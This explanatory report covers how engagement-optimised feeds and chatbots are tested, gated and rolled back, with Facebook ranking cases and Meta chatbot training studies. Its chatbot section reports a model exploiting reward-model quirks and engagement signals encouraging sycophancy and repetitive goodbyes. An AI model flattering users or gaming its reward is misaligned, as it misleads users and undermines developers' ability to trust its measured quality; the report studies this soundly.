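# Release gating and rollback for AI products optimised on engagement metrics

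## How engagement-driven products are tested and released

Release gating is the practice of holding back a product, or a change to one, until it meets set conditions. Each condition is called a release gate, and might be a safety test the product must pass or an experiment in which no important measure gets worse. A rollback returns users to an earlier version after a launch. Software companies do both routinely, mostly because of crashes and bugs. This is harder with social media feeds and chatbots, because companies tune many of these products to engagement metrics, which are logged measures of use such as time spent, sessions, return visits, likes or comments. The logs record a crash as a fault, but if someone scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it, they record a long session, which counts in the product's favour.

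Engagement metrics are proxy metrics, which are measurable substitutes for a goal that is hard to measure. The goal here is the product's value to its users and, through advertising, to the company. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that companies use engagement because a goal such as "keep users happy" does not help a computer choose which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Engagement does, because every post in a feed produces an immediate record of what the user did with it.

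### Ranking a feed

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items each user sees. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A quick filter then narrows the remaining items, possibly billions of them, to a manageable set of candidates. Ranking scores each candidate, and a final pass adjusts the order for qualities such as variety.

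Most of what matters here happens in the scoring. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on this item: like it, comment on it, share it, watch it to the end. The system then adds up the estimates, each multiplied by a weight:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is the importance the company attaches to that action. Items with the highest scores go to the top.

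The model learns the probabilities from data, but in the classic design people choose the weights, and a small change to one weight can reorder the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like and a comment each have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07. If the weight of a comment is raised to 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B now ranks above A even though nobody has written a rule about either post.

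Real formulas are longer but have this shape. X released the source code of its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and describes the final score there as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that an earlier formula, from when X was called Twitter, also gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of industry practice, and draws on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. It reports that a full ranking system often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Many platforms include quality scores that are the same for every viewer, and some include predicted answers to survey questions,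 such as whether a post was worth the user's time. The next section covers Facebook's 2018 weights, the best-known example of the effects a few weights can have.

### Training and choosing a chatbot

A chatbot writes replies rather than sorting a list of posts, so engagement affects it through how developers train the model and which trained version they release. Developers train the model partly with a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The score usually comes from a second model trained to predict which replies people will prefer.

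In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used heart emojis as a training signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply to leave a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a model to predict the hearts, combined its score with existing scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested the result on real users. With weights of 0.1 for hearts, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, heart reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3 for hearts, heart reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People tend to leave hearts on goodbyes, and under the heavier weight the chatbot's replies contained "bye" about four times as often as before, sometimes in consecutive replies.

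The same heart-predicting model can serve as a release gate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users later gave. Han and colleagues conclude that a company could use the score to block a worse version before it reaches users. They add that the company would also need separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score mainly captures positive tone.

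*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort, behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was higher engagement, which it pursued over 15 versions with a reward signal based mainly on rankings by trained annotators. It selected training examples partly by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user would leave a thumbs-up. The team decided against using these predictions as a direct reward, partly because users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Training on thumbs-up therefore encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

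### One change, from proposal to rollback

A plan to raise the weight on predicted comments in a feed, for example, begins in a product team with a numerical target. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the metrics that guide a whole company, such as daily users and revenue, from those a team has to move over six to twelve months and those it checks before a single launch. Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, so a team has reason to back a proposal that promises more comments this quarter.

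Engineers first test the change offline by running the new formula on records of past sessions and checking that its output looks sensible. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which offline tests produce a few promising candidates, live tests choose among them, and the winners become the starting point for the next round. Chatbot teams do something similar with stored prompts. Nie and colleagues ran automatic checks for faults such as needless refusals, a preachy tone or too many emojis, and measured how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's. A new version also had to pass automated safety checks and a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke bad output.

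The next step is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. The users who do not get the change form the control group. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Platforms run many of these tests in parallel, and the people in them do not know it, as Knott and colleagues point out. A launch test typically runs for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

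In tests of the Meta characters, Nie and colleagues usually put 10% of traffic into each group and read the results after seven days. They used two main metrics. Engagement breadth is the share of periods during the week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is total engagement per person among people who engaged at least once. For each metric, the test result is the lift, the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the control group's. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch had a positive lift, with the largest at 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

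A careful team also sets guardrail metrics, such as loading time and crash rates, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit even if it improves the main metric. What these guardrails protect depends on who chooses them. When Meta tested the twelfth version of its character model on prompts from real users, the reward model preferred its replies 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But among real users, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited quirks of the reward model, and it capped the preference rate at 65% for later versions. This guardrail is sensible, but it protects engagement. None of the response metrics that Nie and colleagues tabulate measures compulsive use or emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships or harms daily life.

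The results go to a launch review, the meeting or sign-off at which somebody decides whether to ship. Companies publish little about these reviews, though OpenAI set out its own steps after withdrawing a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Usually the team that built the change presents it, data scientists interpret the experiment, and more senior managers settle the cases in which the metrics conflict. The figures in front of them are mostly changes in clicks, in impressions (the number of items shown) and in quality scores. Two platforms at the 2023–24 workshop-era discussions

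 that Cunningham and colleagues summarise also asked users how satisfied they were. Most ranking changes moved the answers too little to detect, and an internal Facebook document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

If the reviewers approve, the company releases the change in stages, to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half, and checks for problems at each stage. To measure the lasting effect, it can also run a backtest, or holdout, which keeps some users on the old version after the launch. Cunningham and colleagues say holdouts typically last six to twelve months. Narayanan says a six-month test is too slow in most cases, and that only a few important design decisions get one. Both accounts can be true if long holdouts mostly cover a team's whole bundle of changes and few single changes have their own.

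Rolling back a release is technically simple. An engineer can reset a weight in minutes, and a chatbot company that has kept the previous model can serve it again. But someone first has to notice a reason to roll back, and by then the team has usually counted the engagement gain towards its target.

### Heavy use and compulsive use

Compulsive use, which company documents often call "problematic use", is use that a person finds hard to control and that also interferes with sleep, work, study or relationships. Someone who spends three hours a day in a group for new parents and is glad of it is a heavy user, while someone who spends one hour, always after midnight, and keeps failing to stop may well be a compulsive one.

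Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) surveyed users about problematic use in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*. All three worked at Facebook, so they could match the answers of 20,505 American users, collected in May 2018, with server logs for the preceding four weeks. Problem users were those who reported a serious harm, such as losing sleep to Facebook "very often" or "always", and also reported either very little or no control over their time on the site or strong worry about missing posts. After weighting, 3.1% of US users met this standard, and people under 25 were almost twice as likely to meet it as other age groups. The researchers considered the figure an upper bound because stricter definitions require more symptoms.

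Problematic use shows up only weakly in the logs. Problem users spent 21.6% more time on the site than comparable users, and a larger share of their sessions fell between midnight and 4 a.m. They were also 2.6 times as likely to have deactivated their accounts and come back during those four weeks. That may reflect failed attempts to cut down, though people also deactivate before an exam and return as planned. The difference in time spent was 0.28 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily and no cut-off in hours would separate them. Women in the sample spent 16% more time on Facebook than men, yet men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use.

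Estimates also depend on the definition. Other internal research put problematic use at about 12.5% of Facebook's users worldwide and roughly 10% in the United States, according to The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. In *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), notes on its own study, Meta replied that the researchers had chosen a deliberately broad definition and that some questions assumed the respondent had a problem. The answers also could not show whether Facebook disrupted people's sleep or people who slept badly turned to Facebook. Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, said that problematic use "does not equal addiction" (Onmanorama, 2021).

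These are fair objections to a headline percentage, but they are much weaker against an experiment. If a company asks two randomly formed groups the same questions, loose wording affects both, so a reliable difference between their answers still points to the change being tested.

### The case for engagement as a sign of value

People seem to want ranked feeds, at least in the sense that they use them more and keep returning. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that similar experiments lowered retention (the rate at which users keep coming back) for months or years. The chronological feeds were not obviously healthier. In the 2020 experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook,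 though the ranked feed had less of it partly because of its quality filters.

Ranking also finds posts that users could not easily find themselves. Narayanan notes that by 2016, before Instagram ranked its feed, people were missing 70% of the posts in it. He adds that recommendations can find an audience for subjects too small to support a dedicated account, like new restaurants in a modest-sized town. Even the problem users in Cheng and colleagues' survey rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than other users rated theirs. The researchers thought it unlikely that these people were merely justifying their habits, since they did not rate their interactions on the site as any more meaningful.

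Retention is also a measure of use, so it cannot distinguish a satisfied person who comes back every day from one who cannot stop. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Moehring and colleagues therefore sort signals by how much deliberation they involve. A bookmark, a long comment or a survey answer is usually better evidence of what a person wants than a click or a pause in scrolling. On this view, engagement is evidence of value, but some actions are much stronger evidence than others, and the most common actions tend to be the least deliberate.

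### What a short test can miss

A harmful change can pass an honest two-week test because lost sleep and falling grades may take months to build up. The effect on use can also reverse over that time. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, which mainly meant weaker defences against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was growing. Facebook also found that extra notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year. A company relying on two weeks of data would probably have made the wrong choice in each case, even by its own measure.

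Longer tests on the same metrics would catch changes that eventually drive people away, but they would not reliably catch compulsive use, because people who struggle to stop using a product are still using it.

The harm may also fall on a small group. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Their example is diet videos, which may be fine for most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. An average over the whole test group doesn't show this, and teams that look at subgroups have fewer people to compare.

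That leaves surveys, and here the arithmetic is unkind. As an illustration, suppose that 3.0% of a product's users report compulsive use, close to Cheng and colleagues' estimate, and that a proposed change would raise this to 3.2%. For a product with 100 million users, that is 200,000 more people. The number of survey answers that the company needs from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

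with p₁ = 0.030 and p₂ = 0.032. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which limits false alarms, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 118,000 per group. If one person in a hundred responds to the survey, the company has to invite nearly 12 million people in each group. A more ordinary survey, with 10,000 answers per group, would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the rise.

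Time spent can be measured without invitations, because servers log it for everyone. With 10 million users in each group, the same kind of test can detect a shift of roughly one eight-hundredth of a standard deviation. Launch reviewers therefore see a precise figure for the gain, while the harm, if anyone has asked users about it, is reported as "no significant difference". Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that null results of this kind do not show that platforms have no effect on well-being.

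Surveys also miss people who have left the product or are taking a break from it. Still, increases in compulsive use are easier to detect when a company tests many changes together. If ten changes each added 0.2 percentage points, compulsive use would rise from 3.0% to 5.0%, and about 1,500 answers per group would be enough to detect the increase. If a company ran a backtest that withheld a year of changes from some users, and surveyed both groups, a modest survey could detect an increase that each of the ten launch tests would probably miss.

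## Facebook's 2018 feed ranking change and the Reels launch

In January 2018 Facebook, the company now called Meta, announced a new way of ranking the News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, described the plan in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher, and it would show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. It called this goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

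Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that he cited research finding that passive viewing, especially of video, did less for well-being than interacting with other people. He warned that time spent would probably fall. By the end of January, changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%, according to Fortune (2018).

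Facebook had a second, less publicised reason for the change, which was that people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017. The company put the MSI plan together quickly that December, according to internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business. Posts about people's own lives had been declining for years. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would likely leave an app that was bad for them. The two reasons are compatible, but Facebook could count comments every day and had no such count of well-being, so it judged the change largely by interactions.

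Outsiders know about these discussions mainly through the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 internal documents shared by Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's civic integrity team. (Integrity teams work to reduce false, hateful and otherwise harmful content.) Congress received redacted copies in 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021), and Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues later published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The papers include finished experiments, proposals, arguments and guesses. They are good evidence of what particular employees found and told their managers, but weaker evidence of why executives made their decisions.

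### The point system

Facebook measured the success of the change in points. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation was worth five. A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

Suppose one post gets 100 likes and two significant comments, while another gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and ten significant comments. Before multipliers, the first scores 160 points and the second 420. The second post's score would be the same whether the commenters comforted or insulted its author.

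The feed's ranking formula used similar values. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report, based on the papers, that the formula had counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes since 2017. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it probably signals a stronger response. Publicly, the company told the news site Mashable only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

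The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed time spent falling, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose. Facebook was therefore willing to accept less time spent when other engagement metrics improved. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said in an article carried by Canal Meio that Facebook had tested several versions of the system before launch and done significant research.

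### What researchers reported about outrage

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. The ranking change did have some good effects, because content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and people found it more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. The problems came mostly from the weight the ranking gave to comments and reshares, which applied to public posts about politics as well as to a friend's request for advice.

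That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people supposedly say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The shares alone would have been worth at least 65,000 points before multipliers. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

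Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a team of Facebook data scientists took up the complaint in a memo, writing that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". Other internal memos reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

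Political parties adapted too. Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame Facebook. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a party's staff can see which of their posts spread.

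Outside data showed a similar pattern. About fourteen months after the announcement, Nieman Lab's *One year in* summarised figures from the tracking company NewsWhip, which showed that divisive subjects such as abortion and guns had become more prominent and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of this came from the formula and how much from the news.

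In a later experiment, around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Facebook removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. According to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, removing them cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. It also reduced clicks and reactions and left people knowing less about the news, but had no significant effect on political polarisation.

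The result supports what Facebook's researchers said about the content reshares carried, and it gives some support to the company's public defence. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that ranking changes were not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But the researchers made a narrower point in their memos, about what the formula promoted and how publishers and parties responded. An experiment on individual users cannot measure that response, because a Polish party writes the same posts for all users.

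Almost none of this evidence concerns well-being, the stated aim of the change. Facebook's May 2018 survey of problematic use did not compare people on the old and new formulas. The company later measured well-being directly in studies of hidden like counts and account deactivation.

### The limits on removing downstream predictions

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The integrity team later focused on a part of the ranking formula called "downstream MSI". This raised a post's score for a user if Facebook predicted that other people would comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

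For example, suppose Facebook expects a friend's holiday photo to earn 10 points from a user's own interactions, and an angry political post to earn 6. If it also expects the political post to earn 8 points from people further down the chain, that post totals 14 and ranks first. Without those 8 points, the photo ranks first.

In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing the downstream part limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other kinds of post. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She reported that he was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

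Stepanov's memo, written for colleagues after the meeting, is better evidence than a recollection years later, though it gives only her version of what Zuckerberg said. If her account is right, his condition was hard to meet. The downstream part promoted posts likely to collect comments and reshares, which MSI counted. Removing it would therefore tend to lower MSI, however much harmful content was removed as a result. Using MSI as a guardrail metric made it harder for the integrity team to correct the formula.

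Facebook was more willing to make such changes in countries at risk of violence, and was already changing the formula in a few, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. An internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. The test would assign 3% of users to three test conditions and 1% to a control group. The conditions covered resharing speed, the depth of reshare chains and the removal of downstream predictions, and the team wanted to find which best reduced inflammatory content. It intended to use these measures only in crises.

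In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. He also argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and said this was why the company has an integrity team.

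### The anger reaction, from five likes to zero

The weight of the angry reaction took three years to reach zero. When Facebook introduced the higher weights in 2017, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Merrill and Oremus trace the later values through internal documents:

| Date | Like | Angry | Love and sad |
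|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts containing political or health misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. From July that year, staff circulated proposals to count some reactions as one like or not count them at all. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer. That version required senior managers to accept that different emotions could have different values, and at the last minute the company dropped the plan to expand the measures worldwide. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". The cautious choice was to treat all emotions alike, and some staff had reasons to support it. One called anger a "core human emotion", and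 another observed that posts that make people angry may be essential to a protest against a corrupt government.

A Cato Institute commentary objects that the angry reaction was never especially favoured, since every emoji had the same weight and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. Facebook's weekly counts support this, with 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would be worth about 2.1 billion points and the loves 55 billion.

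Angry reactions contributed a small share of all ranking points, but they clustered on the worst posts. Because the formula ranks posts individually, that small share can decide the position of a post that gets most of its own points from anger. Facebook's own results support this. After it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", according to company data scientists. Users' level of activity on Facebook did not change.

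That result weakens the assumption that reducing harmful content must lower engagement. It suggests that the company could have removed a harmful weight earlier with little or no loss of use, had it been willing to run the test. Zuckerberg may still have been right to expect the downstream change to lower engagement, since it would have affected far more of the score.

Other weights caused similar problems. Facebook set high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video could go as high as 600 times the normal level, which helped poor-quality videos spread very fast. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes. In 2019 a data scientist also discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit, so halving a suspect post's score, as Facebook often did, could fail to demote it. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee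 wrote. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion and would stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Facebook corrected several of these faults only after harm appeared. New America's *Meta's Missteps* quotes a staff comment in which an engineer described the company's idea of better engineering as "making something poorly, then coming back to fix it later".

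### The "bad for the world" experiment

In November 2020, Facebook engineers and data scientists used the company's internal network to share the results of a series of experiments they called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) saw a summary and describe the steps in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

Facebook first asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to choose "bad" for posts that had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. Facebook then used the answers to train a machine-learning model that could estimate how a user would judge posts outside the survey, so that it could apply these judgements to the whole feed.

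In the first test, the ranking system demoted posts that the model predicted users would call bad for the world. This made objectionable content less visible, but it also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote, and it looked for another approach.

In the second test, the team demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds than under the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved the second version.

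Facebook launched an improvement on what it had before, but it rejected a version that removed more of the content users objected to. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, replied that Facebook never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the reporters had no authority over decisions. By saying "solely", he left open the possibility that usage was one of several considerations. In its own written summary, the team gave the fall in sessions as the reason for trying something else.

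How good this trade-off was depends on numbers that Roose and colleagues do not report. If the first version had removed a tenth of the bad posts and reduced sessions by a tenth, many people would have rejected it. If it had removed half of the bad posts and reduced sessions by one in a thousand, rejecting it would look much worse. The survey answers also do not establish that a post harmed the person reading it, since a user may call a post bad for the world because it is cruel, because it is false, or because it supports the other party.

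The fall in sessions also does not show what users lost, since they may have missed posts they valued or stopped checking arguments that made them miserable. Asking both test groups whether they were satisfied with their use, or had trouble controlling it, would have helped tell these cases apart. A longer test might also have shown whether sessions recovered, as watch time did after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

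As Haugen told Congress, Facebook had also tested its safety measures by turning them off for some users, who then saw more misinformation, low-quality posts and "sexual/shocking" content. This works like a backtest, and it shows that Facebook could find out what a safety measure achieved before deciding whether to keep it.

### The temporary measures of the 2020 election

Facebook spent months preparing "break glass" measures, emergency changes for use if people disputed the result of the November 2020 presidential election. In the days after the vote, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the election were going viral. President Donald Trump was already calling the result rigged, and stories about discarded and miscounted ballots were among the most popular news on the site.

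The employees proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers based on signs of the quality of their journalism. The score normally had little influence on the feed. Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight, according to three people with knowledge of the decision. Large news organisations such as CNN and NPR became much more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so.

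At a staff meeting the following week, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Some wanted to make it permanent even though its effect on time spent was unclear. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said Facebook would learn from the experiments even if it rolled them back.

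Rosen explained what the company had planned, but not whether the feed was better with the change, which was what employees had asked. Lifting such a measure can still be reasonable. A private company that permanently favours some publishers, using a score they cannot see or contest, has a lot of power over the news, and a rule that suits the week after a disputed election may be wrong for an ordinary month.

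After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook restored some emergency measures that it had undone weeks earlier. Among other steps, it capped the weight on live video at 60. It did not answer the reporters' questions about that weight.

Political calculation may have blocked or limited other measures. One would have notified people who had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check, as Facebook already did for false claims about Covid-19. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed it because they feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared false news from right-wing sites. Another measure would have demoted "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke many hateful comments. Two people also said that the policy team confined this measure to groups because applying it to pages would mainly have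 affected right-wing publishers.

Rosen disputed both accounts. He said the notices had worked less well than the company hoped, and that demoting pages for their comments could punish publishers for their followers' behaviour or let opponents sabotage a page by posting abuse on it. The risk of sabotage is real, whatever the company's motive was. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, argue from internal documents that this fear did stop changes to the feed. Facebook denied withholding any change because of its effect on one party.

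In the following years Facebook showed users less political and news content in general. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines the effects, including whether the changes affected only the untrustworthy sources that Facebook first targeted or all kinds of news pages. Facebook still uses the signals behind MSI. Meta tells users that likes, comments and reshares help it predict what is meaningful to them, but it does not publish the current weights.

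### Reels and the competition with TikTok

Instagram launched Reels, its short-video feed, in 2020 in response to TikTok's rapid growth. In March 2026 the BBC journalists Marianna Spring and Mike Radford published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at Meta and TikTok, in a report that MyJoyOnline also carried. The material on Meta combines internal documents with former employees' memories, and the documents support some claims much better than others.

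The strongest evidence about Reels is a Meta research paper that Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher, gave to the BBC. It found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent. This shows that Meta knew of a difference after launch. The figures do not show how common such comments were, since a rise from four comments in 10,000 to seven is also 75%. They also do not separate the effect of weak safeguards from the effect of showing people's videos to more strangers, who may be ruder than friends.

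In Motyl's judgement, Meta launched Reels without sufficient safeguards and moved as fast as it could. He may not have seen the launch from inside, because the BBC report gives both 2019 and 2021 as the year he started there. He was better placed to describe the period after the launch, when, he said, safety staff needed the agreement of the teams that ran Reels before they could introduce a protective feature. He said those teams had a reason to refuse, "because toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic".

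If Motyl's account is accurate, the release gate made safety changes harder to release, because a team that wanted to protect users had to persuade colleagues whose own targets might suffer, and no independent reviewer settled the matter. Such an arrangement would produce weak protections even if nobody wanted users to come to harm. The 2020 documents describe a similar constraint on Facebook's feed, where the integrity team's proposals had to avoid reducing MSI or sessions. This similarity makes Motyl's account more believable, but it is not direct evidence about Reels.

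A former senior employee said Meta put 700 people into expanding Reels while refusing safety teams two child protection specialists and ten more people for election work. Brandon Silverman, who joined Facebook when it bought CrowdTangle, the monitoring tool he founded, remembered hearing about the 700 positions while safety teams struggled to get approval for a few staff. He attended some senior discussions at the time and described Zuckerberg as "very paranoid" about competition.

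The most serious allegation comes from an engineer the BBC calls Tim. His team had worked to reduce "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal material such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said that senior management then told engineers to allow more of it because Meta was losing ground to TikTok. He remembered being told that "the stock price is down". People around him were looking for another 2% or 3% of revenue in the next quarter. Tim attributed the decision to a senior vice president who, he believed, reported directly to Zuckerberg.

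The BBC quotes no order, launch review or experiment that records this decision, but Motyl's documents show that Meta understood the incentive. According to one internal study, people engage heavily with material that outrages them, and the ranking system treats this engagement as a sign that they want more. According to another, the financial incentives created by the company's algorithms did not appear to match its mission. Tim's account is therefore plausible, because relaxing the limits on borderline posts would probably have raised engagement and people at Meta knew it. The claim that a senior executive ordered the change for that reason still rests on one anonymous engineer's memory.

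Meta denied the claims. "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," the company said, and it pointed to its strict policies, a decade of investment in safety and the protections built into its accounts for teenagers. This denial depends on the word "deliberately". Motyl's complaint about approvals could hold even if nobody intended to amplify harm, because product teams could have blocked safety features simply to protect their own targets. Tim's claim does depend on intent, and the experiment results and launch decisions for the borderline-content change could settle it.

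## Instagram's hidden like counts and Meta's deactivation study

Project Daisy was Instagram's attempt to hide like counts. Its experiment results and part of the internal argument about it are public. Instagram normally shows everyone how many likes a post has. In November 2019, Meta announced a version that still showed people the likes on their own posts but hid the totals on everyone else's.

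The main aim was to reduce negative social comparison, which is feeling worse after comparing yourself with other people. Many teenagers had told Meta's researchers that they felt bad when their posts got few likes, and deleted them. Of the teenagers who had started a post and given up on it, 70% said they felt anxious or stressed when deciding whether to share. Meta also wanted to signal that it "cares about wellbeing", according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard Kennedy School discussion paper that reconstructs the project from the Facebook Papers.

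### What hiding the counts did

Meta gave the new version to 12% of Instagram's monthly users for six weeks, from 14 November to 25 December 2019. It called this a network test, which usually means giving a change to clusters of connected people. Clustering matters for like counts because a teenager who worries about classmates seeing a low number is helped only if the classmates have the new version too. Meta also ran a standard A/B test, and it surveyed users before the change and again in the third and seventh weeks.

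The commercial losses were small. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Time spent fell by 0.29%, likes by 1.2% and comments by 2.1%. Teenagers also liked and commented less, but their time spent and daily use did not change measurably. People did not post measurably more, although Meta had hoped that hiding like counts would reduce the pressure of sharing.

These are younger users' average survey scores from the seventh week, apparently out of five. Each group had about 2,700 people.

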